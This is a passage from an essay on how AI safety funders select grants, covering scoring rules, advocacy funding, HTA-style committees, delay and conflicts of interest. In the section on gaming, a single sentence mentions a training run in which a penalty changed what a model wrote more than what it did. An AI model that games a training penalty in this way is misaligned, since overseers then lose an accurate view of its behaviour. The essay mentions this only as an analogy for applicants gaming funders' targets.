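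Plans aren't a reliable substitute for records either. SFF expected its track for freedom-related projects to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but the track recommended $14 million. In 2026, SFF gave the same estimate and the track recommended $31 million.

### The dispute over scoring rules and advocacy

Some applicants rejected by AI safety funders say the funders rely too much on intuition. They complain that major funders don't score most AI policy applications against written criteria with fixed weights, and that rejection letters contain no scores or benchmarks. Applicants then don't know what to improve, and funders can't easily check whether their staff chose the projects that best fit the funder's aims or just those that felt familiar.

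These critics also think funders favour research over advocacy, such as drafting bills and persuading legislators to pass them. Many grantmakers used to be researchers. The critics argue that AI policy already has good ideas that nobody is promoting, so another paper adds little. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave this some support by ranking advocacy, policy and governance highest among fields needing more resources. But a shortage of advocates doesn't show that a particular advocacy group would use the next dollar well, and the critics have an obvious interest in the outcome.

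Funders do have some rules. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had a public list of considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but its staff weighed them holistically. Assessors at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5, and the fund paid for those whose average score passed a threshold. The score had no fixed components, so two assessors could give the same number for unrelated reasons. In the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone replying for the fund guessed that its managers made explicit calculations for 5 to 20 percent of grants.

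Grantmakers have offered two main defences. One is that nobody can estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work accurately, so a qualitative judgement is the best available. The other is that applicants would game explicit targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Separately, donors in the United States get less favourable tax treatment for supporting lobbying groups, which limits the money available to those groups.

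Uncertainty is a good reason to write estimates as ranges, but it doesn't justify leaving a funder's criteria unwritten. Gaming is a more serious problem. In the Google training run, for example, a penalty changed what a model wrote more than what it did. A funder can limit the damage by letting assessors overrule a score if they explain why in writing.

A funder that scores proposals should multiply the scores for each step, as it would the probabilities, rather than add them. Suppose it gives up to 5 points for each of the three steps in the worked example, the last of which is adoption by developers. If it adds the scores, a proposal with 5, 5 and 0 gets 10 points and beats one with 3, 3 and 3, which gets 9. But the first proposal has no chance of adoption, so it can't avert any harm. Multiplying the scores gives 0 and 27.

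Funders could test whether written criteria make scoring more consistent. Two assessors could independently score the same 50 proposals, using the criteria for some and not for others, and the funder could compare how often their scores agree in each group. Even close agreement wouldn't show that the scores predict success, since both assessors could share the same bias.

### What calculation leaves out

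Tom Drake's 2023 comparison for the Center for Global Development (CGD) sets HTA beside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the most beneficial ways to give. Drake wants the movement's funders to keep their calculations but add formal discussion and give the people affected a role, as HTA does.

Drake notes that effective-altruist funders mostly answer to donors, who are usually not the people their grants are meant to help. HTA agencies invite patients to take part because the decisions affect their health, whether or not they pay. Drake suggests that funders try HTA-like procedures and commission an independent group to work on methods for setting priorities.

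Drake is also concerned that funders may treat a programme as equally cost-effective everywhere. GiveWell does adjust its estimates for local conditions. In early 2023 it extended support for a malaria programme in Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Togo but gave only exit funding in Chad, where the estimated benefit per dollar was too low. AI safety funders could make similar adjustments, since a filter may be worth a lot on a widely used model and almost nothing on one that attackers can easily replace with another.

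Involving the people affected is harder in AI safety than in medicine. Hospital managers can describe what a cyberattack did to their patients, and programmers can explain what they would lose if governments restricted open-weight models. But nobody has yet lived with the systems that research on future systems is meant to make safe. If a committee hears only from people with direct experience, it may favour proven safeguards for that reason alone. It could ask one member to speak for people whom later systems might harm, though that member would be guessing at their interests.

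### A committee for AI safety grants

The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already uses part of such a process. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and the project funded 60.

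That round compared alignment projects only with each other. A committee that also had to consider filters, security and advocacy would need a common measure of benefit. Some grantmakers have suggested the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Lowering the chance by 0.01 percentage points is worth 100 microdooms. But a safeguard that prevents fraud or a hospital break-in without affecting the chance of catastrophe would score zero, so the committee would still have to decide how to weigh smaller harms.

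The committee would also need estimates at several levels of funding, so it could ask applicants what they would do with half their request, the full amount, and 50 percent more. Analysts who don't vote could check the answers and set out the uncertainties, as they do for NICE. The committee should include people who understand AI models, computer security, government and economics. Each member should record an estimate before the discussion, as in structured expert elicitation. After the decision, the committee could publish its reasons and what it expects each grant to achieve, leaving out details that would help attackers.

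Such a committee takes up little of a large budget. Ten members who each spend 40 hours on a round at $200 an hour would cost $80,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of a $100 million budget but 16 percent of a $500,000 fund. Small funders would therefore do better to share a committee or use simpler rules.

Finding qualified people is harder than paying them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical funding, though the foundation had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Committee members might therefore do more good by finding or creating new projects than by reviewing existing ones a second time.

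Delay is the strongest objection to committee review if advanced AI could arrive soon. Coefficient Giving has cut steps from its process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Suppose that, in the worked example, a three-month committee review adds a 10 percent chance that the research comes too late. At the best split, the research would lose an expected 5 of its 50 units. The committee would be worthwhile only if it improved the choice of grants by more than 5 units.

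Funders can reserve the slow process for large grants. SFF lets about 40 people approve quick grants between rounds, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and considers the same applicants for more money in its next full round. Making clear who can approve or veto grants also saves time. In 2026 SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants. The company that runs SFF's process later said it had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, and that the round's process had caused confusion and delays.

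That panel also shows how hard it is to avoid conflicts of interest in a small field. Of the four members SFF has named, three (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were recommended for SFF funding in 2025. Their advice wasn't necessarily biased, but organisations in that position may judge their competitors or hesitate to criticise a funder they depend on.

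Funding from AI companies creates another conflict of interest. According to Manifund, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, whose research could reveal problems with their products. Some funders try to avoid such conflicts. Coefficient Giving says that when it invests in AI companies, by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't affect its own wealth. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

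A rule that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant could leave a committee without anyone able to judge alignment theory. NICE lets clinical experts give evidence and answer questions about a treatment they use, while committee members with no stake in the treatment make the decision. An AI safety committee could hear from an applicant's colleagues and rivals in the same way, as long as it published their connections and didn't let them vote.
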